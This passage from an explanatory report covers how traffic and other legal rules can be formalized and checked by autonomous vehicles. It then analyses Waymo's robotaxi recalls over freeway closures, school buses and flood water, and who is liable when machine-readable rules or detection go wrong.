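A second look would reduce the 48% to about 8% if the two looks failed independently. But rain that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next, so the reduction could be much smaller. From a mile away, the sign is out of camera range, so the chance stays at 90%.

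False alarms matter more on the ramps without a record, where about a third of the alarms are wrong because open ramps outnumber closed ones by 49 to 1.

### Is a delivery robot a vehicle?

Better detection can't settle what a word in a rule means. The best-known example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Legal philosophers say a word has "open texture" if it is clear in familiar cases but can become doubtful in new ones.

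A delivery robot, for example, is a new case. It has wheels and a motor and carries goods, like a van, but it may be the size of a picnic box and move at walking pace. An engineer could measure its weight, speed and power exactly and still not know whether the rule covers it.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that a word's meaning depends on the purpose of the whole rule. If the rule is meant to keep the park quiet, a nearly silent robot can probably come in. If it is meant to protect people strolling, the answer is less clear, because someone could trip over the robot.

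Fuller thought purpose mattered even in apparently clear cases. Suppose local people want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. It is certainly a truck, but it wouldn't make noise or run anyone over. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller used this example to insist that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself.

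In another of Fuller's examples, a law forbids sleeping in railway stations. At 3 a.m., a passenger waiting for a delayed train is dozing upright. A man has settled down nearby with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. A perfect sleep detector would flag the passenger but not the man with the blanket, although the law is presumably aimed at people like him.

Hart's distinction is the more practical starting point for a compliance checker because software can decide the core cases and return "unknown" for the rest. Fuller's objection still means some of the software's decisions in core cases will be wrong, so people need a way to correct them.

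### How vague is traffic law?

Traffic law is less vague than many other kinds of law. Prakken examined the Dutch rules in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017) and found most of them concrete, because drivers have to coordinate quickly and safely. Some rules are still vague, such as the duty to keep right "as much as possible" and the ban on unnecessary noise.

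Many more terms are clear to people but difficult for machines. For example, drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty, and must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to stop reasonably. A car can measure its distance to the light, but someone has to decide how hard it can reasonably brake.

The broadest rule is Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids endangering or impeding traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions. It can also override a specific rule when following that rule would cause danger.

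Civil liability also requires a careful driver to anticipate other people's mistakes, because the owner of a motor vehicle that injures a pedestrian or cyclist is nearly always liable. One Dutch court remarked that cycling without lights isn't unusual in a large city like Amsterdam. A car needs this kind of local knowledge before its sensors detect anyone.

#### Three ways to design a lawful car

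Prakken compares three approaches to making autonomous cars behave lawfully. Designers can try to guarantee lawful behaviour in advance, but they can't foresee every situation on a public road. They can have the car reason from explicit rules, but such rules don't specify how to apply a vague term or when an unforeseen exception is justified. Or they can train the car on many examples, which may work well in ordinary situations but doesn't guarantee lawful behaviour.

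Prakken thinks all three need a formal version of the law, even if the car never uses it. Whether an action is lawful often depends on how several rules interact, so testers need an exact standard to compare the car's behavior with. Past court cases are a poor substitute because Dutch liability decisions are too few and too varied to produce reliable driving instructions.

For vague terms, Prakken proposes a compliance policy. A company only needs a definite way of driving that satisfies a rule such as "keep right as much as possible", without capturing everything the rule could mean. Governments and manufacturers could agree on suitable standards.

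The most cautious policy isn't always lawful. Police in California stopped a Google car for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. Prakken argues that under Dutch law, driving like this would also break Article 5. A policy for a vague duty may therefore need both an upper and a lower limit.

### Two versions of each German rule

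The largest of these formalization projects, described in *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, 2022), tested how far German rules for highway driving could be made exact. The researchers worked with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company. They found more than 160 relevant rules and formalized 111. Most of the others were definitions.

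The team first built a legal ontology, a structured vocabulary of the things the rules mention and how they are related. They treated basic terms such as "vehicle" and "in front of" as observable entities, assuming a car's perception system could recognise them. They then used these to define more complex terms, such as "enough distance".

The 111 rules needed more than 600 terms, about half of which the team treated as observable. Fewer than 60 terms could not be completely formalized, and only about half of those were vague legal concepts. This supports Prakken's view that traffic law is fairly precise. But the terms that could not be completely formalized appeared in many rules, so the team could completely formalize only 62% of the rules.

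For many vague terms, the researchers wrote a broad and a narrow definition. This gave each rule two versions, one for safely detecting compliance and one for safely detecting violations. For example, the rule on following distance requires drivers to "generally" leave enough room to stop, and nobody can list every exception that "generally" allows.

The compliance version applies the rule to every pair of vehicles outside a convoy. If they all keep enough distance, they comply, even if some could have claimed another exception. To reduce the risk of wrongly reporting a violation, the violation version applies only to vehicles that are outside a convoy and travelling faster than 10 metres per second (36 km/h). This leaves out cars that are just starting to move in a queue.

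| Vehicle | Compliance shown? | Violation shown? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h, enough distance | Yes | No | Compliant |
| 90 km/h, too close | No | Yes | Violation |
| 18 km/h, too close | No | No | **Unknown** |
| In a convoy, too close | Yes | No | Compliant |

The slow car is too close, but an exception might excuse it. Because the vague word has two definitions, the checker can return "unknown", as it does when a sensor reading is missing. A single definition would have forced it to choose an answer.

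The method still assumes that the car can observe the basic terms. The team tested 26 rules in simulation, where the software could take the necessary facts from the simulator's logs. A real car has to detect those facts itself and use the same definitions as the lawyers. If engineers train a detector only on wheeled road vehicles while lawyers count trams as vehicles, the car may break the distance rule near a tram even though the formula is correct.

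### Purpose and status

Whether a van may stop in a Dutch loading bay depends on why it is there, because drivers may not park in a place meant for immediate loading and unloading. A camera can detect a van with its doors open, but the driver may be collecting a parcel or having lunch. Conversely, a driver who has gone indoors to fetch a heavy box may still be loading.

The legal status of a person or vehicle can be just as hard to establish. Dutch road users must not cut through a motorised funeral procession, which may look much like any other line of slow cars. They must also follow instructions from authorised officials who are identified as such. Prakken cites a 2014 report that Google's car detected pedestrians as moving, column-shaped blurs and couldn't recognise a police officer waving for traffic to stop.

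Detection has improved greatly since then, but a uniform could be a costume, and a real officer may be off duty or out of uniform. Indoor robots have the same problem with hospital scrubs. A robot could check a nurse's identity by reading a badge, but the badge may not show whether the nurse is responsible for a particular patient that night.

### Connecting cameras to legal rules

A detector can supply legal facts only if its categories match distinctions in the law. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, derived such categories from the German road traffic regulation. They listed the duties it places on a car, noted which objects each duty involves, and grouped objects involved in exactly the same duties. Trees and walls can share a category despite looking different, but pedestrians and wild animals need separate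 ones because a car may have to yield to a pedestrian.

This produced 39 legal categories. About half are not things a car could hit, and many of those are places, such as built-up areas, where a lower speed limit applies. The largest object-detection dataset in the comparison had 23 categories. One dataset that labels every pixel had 66, but its categories differed substantially from the legal ones.

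Most confusions between the legal categories would lead directly to a violation. The researchers found only two cases where a car could guess cautiously without endangering or holding up other people. The 39 categories understate what the law requires, because the study left out the different kinds of traffic sign and changing states such as the colour of a light. It therefore did not cover the condition in the ramp R order, which is that closure signs are on display.

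#### True or false, but never unknown

Newer systems use a general image model to interpret the scene. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) uses one to turn simulated camera images into true-or-false statements, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is crossing. The software then uses these statements and rules based on Britain's Highway Code to evaluate possible driving actions. It sets separate speed limits for the road layout, other road users, weather and visibility, and applies the lowest.

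Training with this feedback raised the driving model's pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6% on about 3,600 test images. Before the training, the model never slowed for pedestrians when the rules required it to give way, and afterwards the best version always did.

But these scores are calculated as if the image model's answers were correct. If the model misses a pedestrian, the duty to give way is treated as not applying, and the case doesn't count as a failure. Some wet roads may also have been labelled "icy", since the researchers report results for icy roads but describe driving only in clear and rainy weather. Adding "unknown" as a third answer would at least give the image model an option for unclear cases.

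#### A robot guard dog

Wiles connected a camera to legal rules in a small demonstration published in August 2026. In it, an imaginary robot guard dog has a contract to stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of a home at night. The robot must stay within 200 metres of the home and may use a taser. Software looked for a face in an image from Wiles's webcam and passed the result to the contract rules. The rules gave the intended answers in five invented scenarios.

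The camera supplied very little of the evidence, though. Wiles directly entered the distances, the time of day and "taser conditions met". The rule for stopping a person checks only distance and time, so it would produce the same duty even if the image contained no face. It also doesn't distinguish a burglar from the owner coming home late. The demonstration shows that a legal rule can use camera output, but people had already settled most of the difficult conditions.

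Code can also measure the wrong thing from accurate data. In Wiles's earlier test of GPT-4, one rule required satellites to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The generated code measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude, so it would treat a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station as being at the same place. A flat map also ignores height, so it can't distinguish a position on the bridge from one directly below it on ramp R.

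### Which remedy closes which gap

Five remedies are available, and none closes every gap:

| Remedy | No visible sign | Unreliable detection | Vague term | Purpose or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds | No | No | Partly | No |
| Published data | Yes, if current | Partly | No | Status, but rarely purpose |
| Beacons | Partly | Yes, where they work | No | Status, but rarely purpose |
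| Remote staff | Yes, if they can look it up | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Redrafted law | No | Partly | Often | Often |

Numerical thresholds give software a definite answer, but a court may disagree with it. For a term like "heavy fog", two thresholds would be better than one. A company could treat visibility below 50 metres as heavy fog, above 300 metres as acceptable, and anything between as unknown. The car would then have to measure visibility, so part of the problem of interpreting the term becomes one of detection.

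**Published data** is the best way to check facts that have no visible sign, such as a lapsed permit. It also makes camera evidence easier to interpret, as the 0.2% and 48% results show. But Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues note that temporary speed limits are often missing from digital maps. A list of license plates can show that a pickup belongs to the contractor, but not whether its driver is working that night.

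**Beacons** are small radio transmitters that could signal a closure even when a truck or heavy rain hides the signs. Suppose every closure has a beacon that fails 1% of the time, independently of the camera, and no beacon ever transmits at an open ramp. If the record makes closure 90% likely and the camera sees no sign, the chance of closure is 48%. Receiving no beacon signal would reduce it to about 1%. If only half of the closures had beacons, the chance would still be about 31%. A few beacons can confirm some closures, but the lack of a signal is useful evidence only once nearly all closures have them.

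A beacon could also identify an ambulance or an officer, provided that the message has a digital signature.

**Remote staff** can look up a permit, phone a road crew or speak to someone who claims to be an officer. They can also judge whether fog is heavy, as a human driver would, though their judgement doesn't bind a court. They respond too slowly to help at a yellow light, and they can't read a sign if the only available image of it is blurred.

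**Redrafting a law** can remove a difficult condition. German law sets a limit of 50 km/h when fog, snow or rain reduces visibility below 50 metres, so a driver doesn't have to decide whether the fog is heavy. The park could replace "vehicle" with "any powered device that weighs more than 30 kilograms". That would settle whether the rule covers most delivery robots, but it would also ban many electric wheelchairs unless the park added an exception.

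A legislature can also replace a condition that is hard to judge with one that can be checked against published data. The robotaxi's permit could forbid freeway driving "while the highway agency has a fog warning in force" instead of in "heavy fog". Every car could then check the same record. But if heavy fog reached ramp R ten minutes before the agency issued its warning, the new permit would allow freeway driving during those ten minutes, when the old one would have forbidden it. The car would therefore still need a separate safety limit for fog.

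## Robotaxi failures at road closures, school buses and floods

In April 2026, robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo drove past closure signs on freeway ramps in Phoenix. Seven months later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering roadworks. Waymo also issued recalls because its cars passed stopped school buses and failed to stop for flood water.

In a recall, a manufacturer formally reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, with a plan to fix it. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it applies the fix itself, usually by changing the software or the conditions in which the cars may drive. Waymo writes the recall reports and NHTSA publishes them. They are the best public evidence of what went wrong inside the cars, though Waymo has an interest in how they make it look.

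### The freeway recall of June 2026

Freeway trips were still fairly new to Waymo's passengers. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced the first public freeway trips that November, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve how its cars detect and respond to closures.

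On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes under active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. The pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to SFist (2026).

On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems capable of driverless freeway trips. The report gives the cause as "failing to recognize the construction zone" and/or "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

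The report NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy only in general terms, but the amended version of 2 July gives more detail. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to let remote staff give more help to a car that enters one.

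Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and finished on 29 June. Its cars started returning to freeways on 25 June, and public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Waymo said at the time that the cars would drive on freeways throughout its service area, "including areas with construction", according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*.

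### The November ban

The problem had returned by October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes two events that led to the ban. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on U.S. 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

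On 11 November, the California DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, using its power to act immediately against an imminent hazard. The order became public on 17 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* that the entries had continued despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips across the country, although the order applied only in California. It had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

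Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". On 19 November, it filed a recall because, in what it described as unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. The company said it knew of no resulting collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The new recall, number 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and was keeping the cars off freeways.

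The ban is much easier for a car to obey than the closures that led to it, because a map can show which roads are freeways.

### Where the freeway checks failed

A car can enter a closed lane because it has no record of the closure, fails to perceive the signs or cones, gives the closure too little priority, or chooses a poor action. The recall report supports a diagnosis for some of the freeway events but not all.

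#### Phoenix

According to the report, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, which is a failure of perception. There was probably a problem with the closure records too. Waymo calls the construction zones "pre-planned", so a public work-zone feed could have listed them. If a reliable record had reached the cars, the result should have been "unknown" even though they missed the signs. Either the cars had no usable record, or their software gave it too little weight.

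The recall report doesn't show that closure data was available to the cars. Its remedy includes better identification of planned zones, which suggests that Waymo could get such data by June, but not that it had the data in April. In July, Waymo told passengers that it might reroute cars "for reasons known ahead of time". Engadget guessed that these reasons might include construction zones.

#### The Bay Area

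The two causes Waymo gave matter most for the May events, because they need different repairs. Suppose a truck drifts towards a robotaxi and the only free space is behind a row of cones. If the robotaxi recognises the closure but moves over anyway, its priorities are at fault, and a better camera won't help. Changing the priorities won't help if the robotaxi mistakes the space behind the cones for an ordinary lane. Waymo didn't say which cause applied to which of the seven cars, or what the other hazards were.

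The word "prioritizing" also doesn't show that the software had a legal rule against entering a closed lane. The software may have treated the construction zone as a hazard to weigh against others.

The software probably also chose the wrong action after the car entered the closed zone. Avoiding an imminent collision might justify entering a closed lane for a moment, but it wouldn't justify staying there. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), describes the defect as entering a closed zone and continuing "at speed". The remedy slows the car when it *may* be in a construction zone, which is a sensible fallback for an unknown result.

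#### U.S. 101 and Interstate 280

The published accounts of the November events show what the cars did but not why. The closure near Burlingame might have been missing from Waymo's records, or the cars might have misread the cones. The phrase "unusual circumstances" fits either explanation.

A traffic break is different because it starts without notice, so no closure record could have listed the one on Interstate 280 in advance. The car there had to recognise that the patrol vehicles were holding traffic back. It may have failed to do so, or it may have recognised the break and still tried to get past.

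### Moving off too soon

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause of the school-bus recall much more clearly. Cars stopped or slowed for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then set off again while the signals were still on. They moved because the software had classified them as vehicles that might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should get out of the way.

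Waymo's cars had long had features to avoid impeding buses, but the problem appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars began to predict wrongly that they were blocking someone, and the software then put the duty not to impede above the duty to stay stopped. Perception seems to have worked, because the cars had already begun to yield to the bus.

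In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Waymo later linked 12 citations to the same behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled the 3,067 systems that had run the faulty software.

A separate monitor could have caught many of these violations with a rule that ignores predictions:

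> G ( stopped ∧ bus_signals → stopped U ¬bus_signals )

The formula requires a car that has stopped for a bus with its signals on to stay stopped until the signals are off. It would miss the first known event if the car slowed to 5 mph without stopping, so the monitor would also need a rule requiring the car to stop.

A similar mistake may lie behind the other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer directing traffic until something temporarily blocked its view. Rivers describes the defect as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. The software probably treated losing sight of the officer as the end of the instruction. If so, its result changed from "forbidden" to "allowed" because evidence was missing, when it should at most have changed to "unknown". Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

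### Slowing for flood water

The flood recall is mainly about what the car did after detecting the water. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be impassable, but slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 systems.

Slowing down was a poor compromise. It delayed the car a little in shallow water and could still leave it stranded or out of control if the water was too deep. A car that can't tell how deep the water is should stop or turn around before reaching it.

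The flood case, unlike the freeway and school-bus cases, may not have involved breaking a traffic rule. The recall report describes a safety defect and doesn't mention a closure. A flooded road can be legally open until someone closes it, so a checker that looked only for closure orders might have approved the trip.

As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and added weather limits to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. That remedy depends on predicting where the water will be. In May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

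| Case | What the sources establish | Likely failure | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Cars did not recognise closure signs | Perception, perhaps with a missing record | Whether the cars had closure data |
| Bay Area lanes, 18 May 2026 | Cars drove between cones and into closed lanes | Perception or priority, then action | Which cause applied to each car |
| U.S. 101, 5 November 2026 | Three cars entered an active closure | Unclear | The cause, and whether the cars had closure data |
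| School buses, autumn 2025 | Cars moved off to avoid impeding another vehicle | Prediction and priority | Why violations continued after the fix |
| Flooded road, 20 April 2026 | The car detected the water, slowed and went on | Action | What the final fix will be |

### How many closures did the cars handle correctly?

The counts are hard to judge without knowing how often Waymo's cars met a closure and avoided it. The California State Assembly says Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles under its deployment permit since 2023. Dividing that by the seven Bay Area entries of 18 May gives one entry per 8.8 million miles. This rate means very little, because the total includes city streets, where a car can't enter a closed freeway lane, and Waymo opened freeways to the public only in late 2025.

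Waymo told CBS News that it provided more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, but this figure has the same weakness because it includes trips that did not use a freeway.

A better denominator would be the number of times a car approached a closed lane or ramp. If Waymo's cars did so 1,000 times between 1 October and 9 November, the 11 reported incidents would mean a failure rate of about 1%, but with 100,000 approaches the rate would be about 0.01%. Waymo could presumably estimate the number of approaches from its logs, but the recall reports for the spring events don't include it.

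The events also come in clusters. The 13 entries that the first freeway recall lists for April and May happened on only three dates, and the three cars near Burlingame entered the same closure. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so 13 entries are weaker evidence of a high failure rate than 13 separate failures would be. If someone notices in time that one car has driven into a closure, the company can limit the damage by sending the rest of the fleet a temporary no-go rule for that stretch.

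Waymo defends its record mainly with crash statistics, claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. But these statistics don't include cases where a car drives through a work zone without hitting anyone, even if it puts the road crew at risk.

### What the return of the problem shows

Seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on 18 May, after two rounds of corrections. The measures that followed the April events were meant to improve how the cars responded to closures, but the violations happened again. A company can fix one fault and still have another that produces the same kind of violation. In Phoenix the cars missed signs on ramps, while in the Bay Area they drove between cones beside an open lane.

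The autumn events show that the June remedy was not sufficient. By 29 June, every Waymo vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software, and the company was confident enough to send its cars back to areas with construction. At least 11 further incidents occurred despite whatever tests it had run before then.

The remedy may still have had some effect, despite the autumn events. The recall reports list 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The spring list is incomplete, since Waymo's report also refers to "other events". By November, Waymo had also added Austin to its freeway service. If its cars were encountering many more closures, the failure rate could have fallen a lot while the count stayed about the same.

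They also do not show that the original fault came back. The remedy may not have covered the situations the cars met in the autumn, or a later software release may have introduced a new fault, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. The new recall also includes sixth-generation systems, which the June recall did not.

Waymo could test some of these explanations by running the June software on the sensor data recorded in November. If the June version also enters the closed lanes, the remedy probably never covered those situations. If only the newer version does, a later change is the likely cause. A replay becomes less reliable once the simulated car leaves its original path, because the recorded traffic can't react to it, but the software decides whether to enter the lane before that point.

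The school-bus problem has also persisted. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal. That timing is stronger evidence of an inadequate fix than the freeway counts, but it doesn't identify the cause. The 2025 recall addressed cars that moved off to avoid impeding another vehicle. Changing the car's priorities wouldn't prevent violations in which it never recognises the bus's signals.

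Showing that a fix works takes a lot of driving. If cars pass *n* closures without entering any, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 closures in a row without an entry. If its cars passed 100 closures a night (an invented figure), that would take 300 nights, and longer if many cars passed the same few sites.

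Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter, so it can gather some of this evidence without sending driverless cars towards road crews. It will have to count the specialists' interventions carefully, because if a specialist takes control 200 metres before a closed lane, the test doesn't show whether the car would have stayed out on its own.

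## Who answers when the record or the check is wrong

Suppose a robotaxi drives onto ramp R at 22:41 with the closure signs up, and a highway patrol officer sees it. The car's checker had approved the plan. Any of four mistakes could explain this:

| Mistake | What happened at ramp R |
|---|---|
| The authority published a wrong record | The order closes the ramp at 22:00, but the agency's record gave 23:00 |
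| A copilot mistranslated a correct rule | The formula mishandles midnight, so the closure never applies |
| The operator used an outdated copy | The agency had moved the start from 23:00 to 22:00, but the car still had the old hours |
| The robot misread the scene | The cameras missed the signs, and the software took them to be absent |

The officer at the roadside can't tell these four apart, but the difference hardly matters to the state because the company that holds the permit is responsible for all of them. California calls this company the "manufacturer", even if it only added the driving system to another firm's car. The company has certified that the system is designed to obey the Vehicle Code, and the California DMV's regulations make no exception for bad data. It must also show, through insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance, that it can pay court judgments for injuries and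 damage its vehicles cause.

The law is much less settled on who pays in the end, since the company may try to recover its losses from whoever made the mistake. No court seems to have decided a case about a faulty machine-readable traffic rule, so the answers have to come from more general law.

### Who pays for each mistake

If the highway agency published the wrong hour, the company would probably recover little from the agency. California's Government Code protects public bodies from claims over their employees' misrepresentations, including careless ones. Courts have applied this immunity mainly to financial losses, so a road worker injured by the car might have a better claim against the agency than the company, though other immunities could still block the worker's claim. The company's excuse is also weak here because the signs were up.

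A copilot's supplier has no duties of its own under California's permit rules. The DMV can, however, suspend the permit of the company holding it if a contractor submits incorrect information on the company's behalf. Whether the company can recover money from the supplier depends mostly on their contract, and software contracts often cap the supplier's liability.

An injured person could sue the supplier directly. American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product, which matters because makers of defective products can be liable even if they weren't careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court there would still have to decide whether a copilot that wrote one of the car's rules was a component of the car or only a tool its engineers used.

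A copilot can also repeat a mistake from a legal summary. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a page from a service that tracks legislation, summarises a new California law as requiring at least one remote worker for every three driverless passenger vehicles. The enacted text on the same page contains no such ratio.

Responsibility is clearest when the copy is outdated, because the company must keep a customer's car from driving itself until the car has installed the available updates. The company still has this duty if the customer ignores an update.

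Blame is harder to assign if the update never arrived. From July 2028, companies will have to acknowledge an emergency geofencing message within two minutes of receiving it. An acknowledgement will prove that the message arrived. Without one, an investigator will still have to find out whether the message got lost or the company ignored it, but the official who sent it will at least know to call the company.

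If the car misread the scene, the company can shift the blame only if a supplier's part failed. The law hasn't settled what standard the car has to meet. In a negligence case, a court could compare the car with a careful human driver. In a product-liability case, it could ask whether a safer design was available. If a parked truck hid the closure signs at ramp R, a court might excuse a human driver who missed them. It might still fault the car's design if a cheap data feed would have shown that the ramp was closed.

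Permit authorities usually don't oversee indoor robots. If a hospital cart enters the scanner room because its map is out of date, the hospital, the robot's maker and any injured patient would have to settle the matter through their contracts and ordinary liability law.

### California's notice of noncompliance

A traffic ticket normally names a driver, and a driverless car has none. Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The California DMV's regulations set out the procedure:

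1. A police officer sees an apparent violation of the Vehicle Code, or of a local traffic ordinance adopted under it.
2. The officer completes the notice. It must confirm that the car was driving itself and give the alleged violation, the date, the time, the location and the number plate.
3. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice where the car keeps its registration and insurance papers, and may also give it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to the company and the DMV within 72 hours of the incident.
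4. The company passes the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer asked for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous, the company has 24 hours.
5. The DMV may ask the company for more evidence, such as braking and steering commands, camera footage showing what the car was tracking, and audio and video of the stop.
6. The DMV can then leave the matter there, open a wider inquiry, or restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if it has grounds to do so.

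It is unclear when the 72 hours in step 4 begin, because the regulation doesn't specify whether the company receives the notice when the officer leaves it in the car's glovebox or when an employee finds it. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752* reproduces the underlying statute, which counts the 72 hours from when the officer issues the notice but lets the DMV set a different period. A cautious company would use the earlier starting point and have its remote staff record every traffic stop.

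Under the same statute, a notice doesn't create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the company can contest the notice. For example, if the car on ramp R belonged to the road contractor, the company could show that the car was a work vehicle.

The notice also doesn't cover every rule. If the robotaxi drove on the freeway in heavy fog, it would break its permit but not necessarily the Vehicle Code. The DMV could still send the company a "preliminary information notice" about any operation the permit doesn't allow. A credible report from the public is enough for the DMV to send one, so a passer-by's video could start an inquiry even if no officer saw the car.

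#### What the state can do next

The notice carries no fine. FOX LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reports that the law sets no specific financial or criminal punishment. Parking tickets do carry fines, because they don't depend on who was driving. According to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. A robotaxi that parks badly can therefore cost its company more in immediate fines than one that runs a red light.

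The threat to the permit is far more serious than a fine of that size. If a company doesn't answer a request for information, the DMV can suspend or restrict its permit for that alone, after 30 days' notice. When the DMV acts immediately, as it did over Waymo's freeway driving in November, the company has five days to request a hearing. The DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV lifts a restriction once the company's evidence convinces it that the problem is fixed.

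The section on immediate restrictions could easily mislead a copilot because it refers to a hazard from "autonomous vehicle testing", although it belongs to the rules for deployed vehicles. Read literally, it wouldn't apply to a commercial robotaxi service. But another section allows immediate restrictions when deployment poses an imminent hazard, so a company that relied on the literal reading would be wrong.

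### Fines for blocking first responders

In October 2026, International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reported that companies would face fines of up to $10,000 if their vehicles blocked first responders for more than 30 minutes. The law, SB 1246, takes effect on 1 July 2028.

According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, the 30 minutes start only when an emergency official asks the company to send a "local incident technician", a person who can drive or tow the car away. Suppose a robotaxi blocks a fire engine at 14:00. The crew first tries the company's phone line, then asks for a technician at 14:12, and the car is gone at 14:40. The car blocked the engine for 40 minutes, but only the last 28 count toward the 30.

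The company could still owe up to $5,000 if it didn't dispatch the technician immediately. A city attorney or county counsel has to sue for either penalty, and the court decides the amount. The court must consider how serious the violation was and whether it was isolated, and it may consider causes outside the company's control. The larger penalty applies to each vehicle, so a software failure that left 100 commercial robotaxis in the way of emergency crews could cost the company up to $1 million.

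Cities may add their own penalties. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported in July that a city supervisor wanted local fines for the same behaviour. SB 1246 leaves other local enforcement powers in place, so it wouldn't by itself rule out such fines.

### Britain's authorized companies

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility more explicitly. Each authorized vehicle must have an "authorized self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. A service with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during a journey. One company can hold both roles.

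In Britain, if a car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution. The regulator can fine the company, suspend its authorization, or order it to correct the problem. California also treats a driving offence as a matter between the company and its regulator, but the British regulator can impose a fine without relying on a separate law such as SB 1246.

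The two countries also treat neglected updates differently. Under a British Act of 2018, an insurer pays the victims of a crash caused by a self-driving car and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The policy may exclude or limit payment to an insured person who failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. This puts some of the risk on careless owners, whereas California relies on the manufacturer to stop the car.

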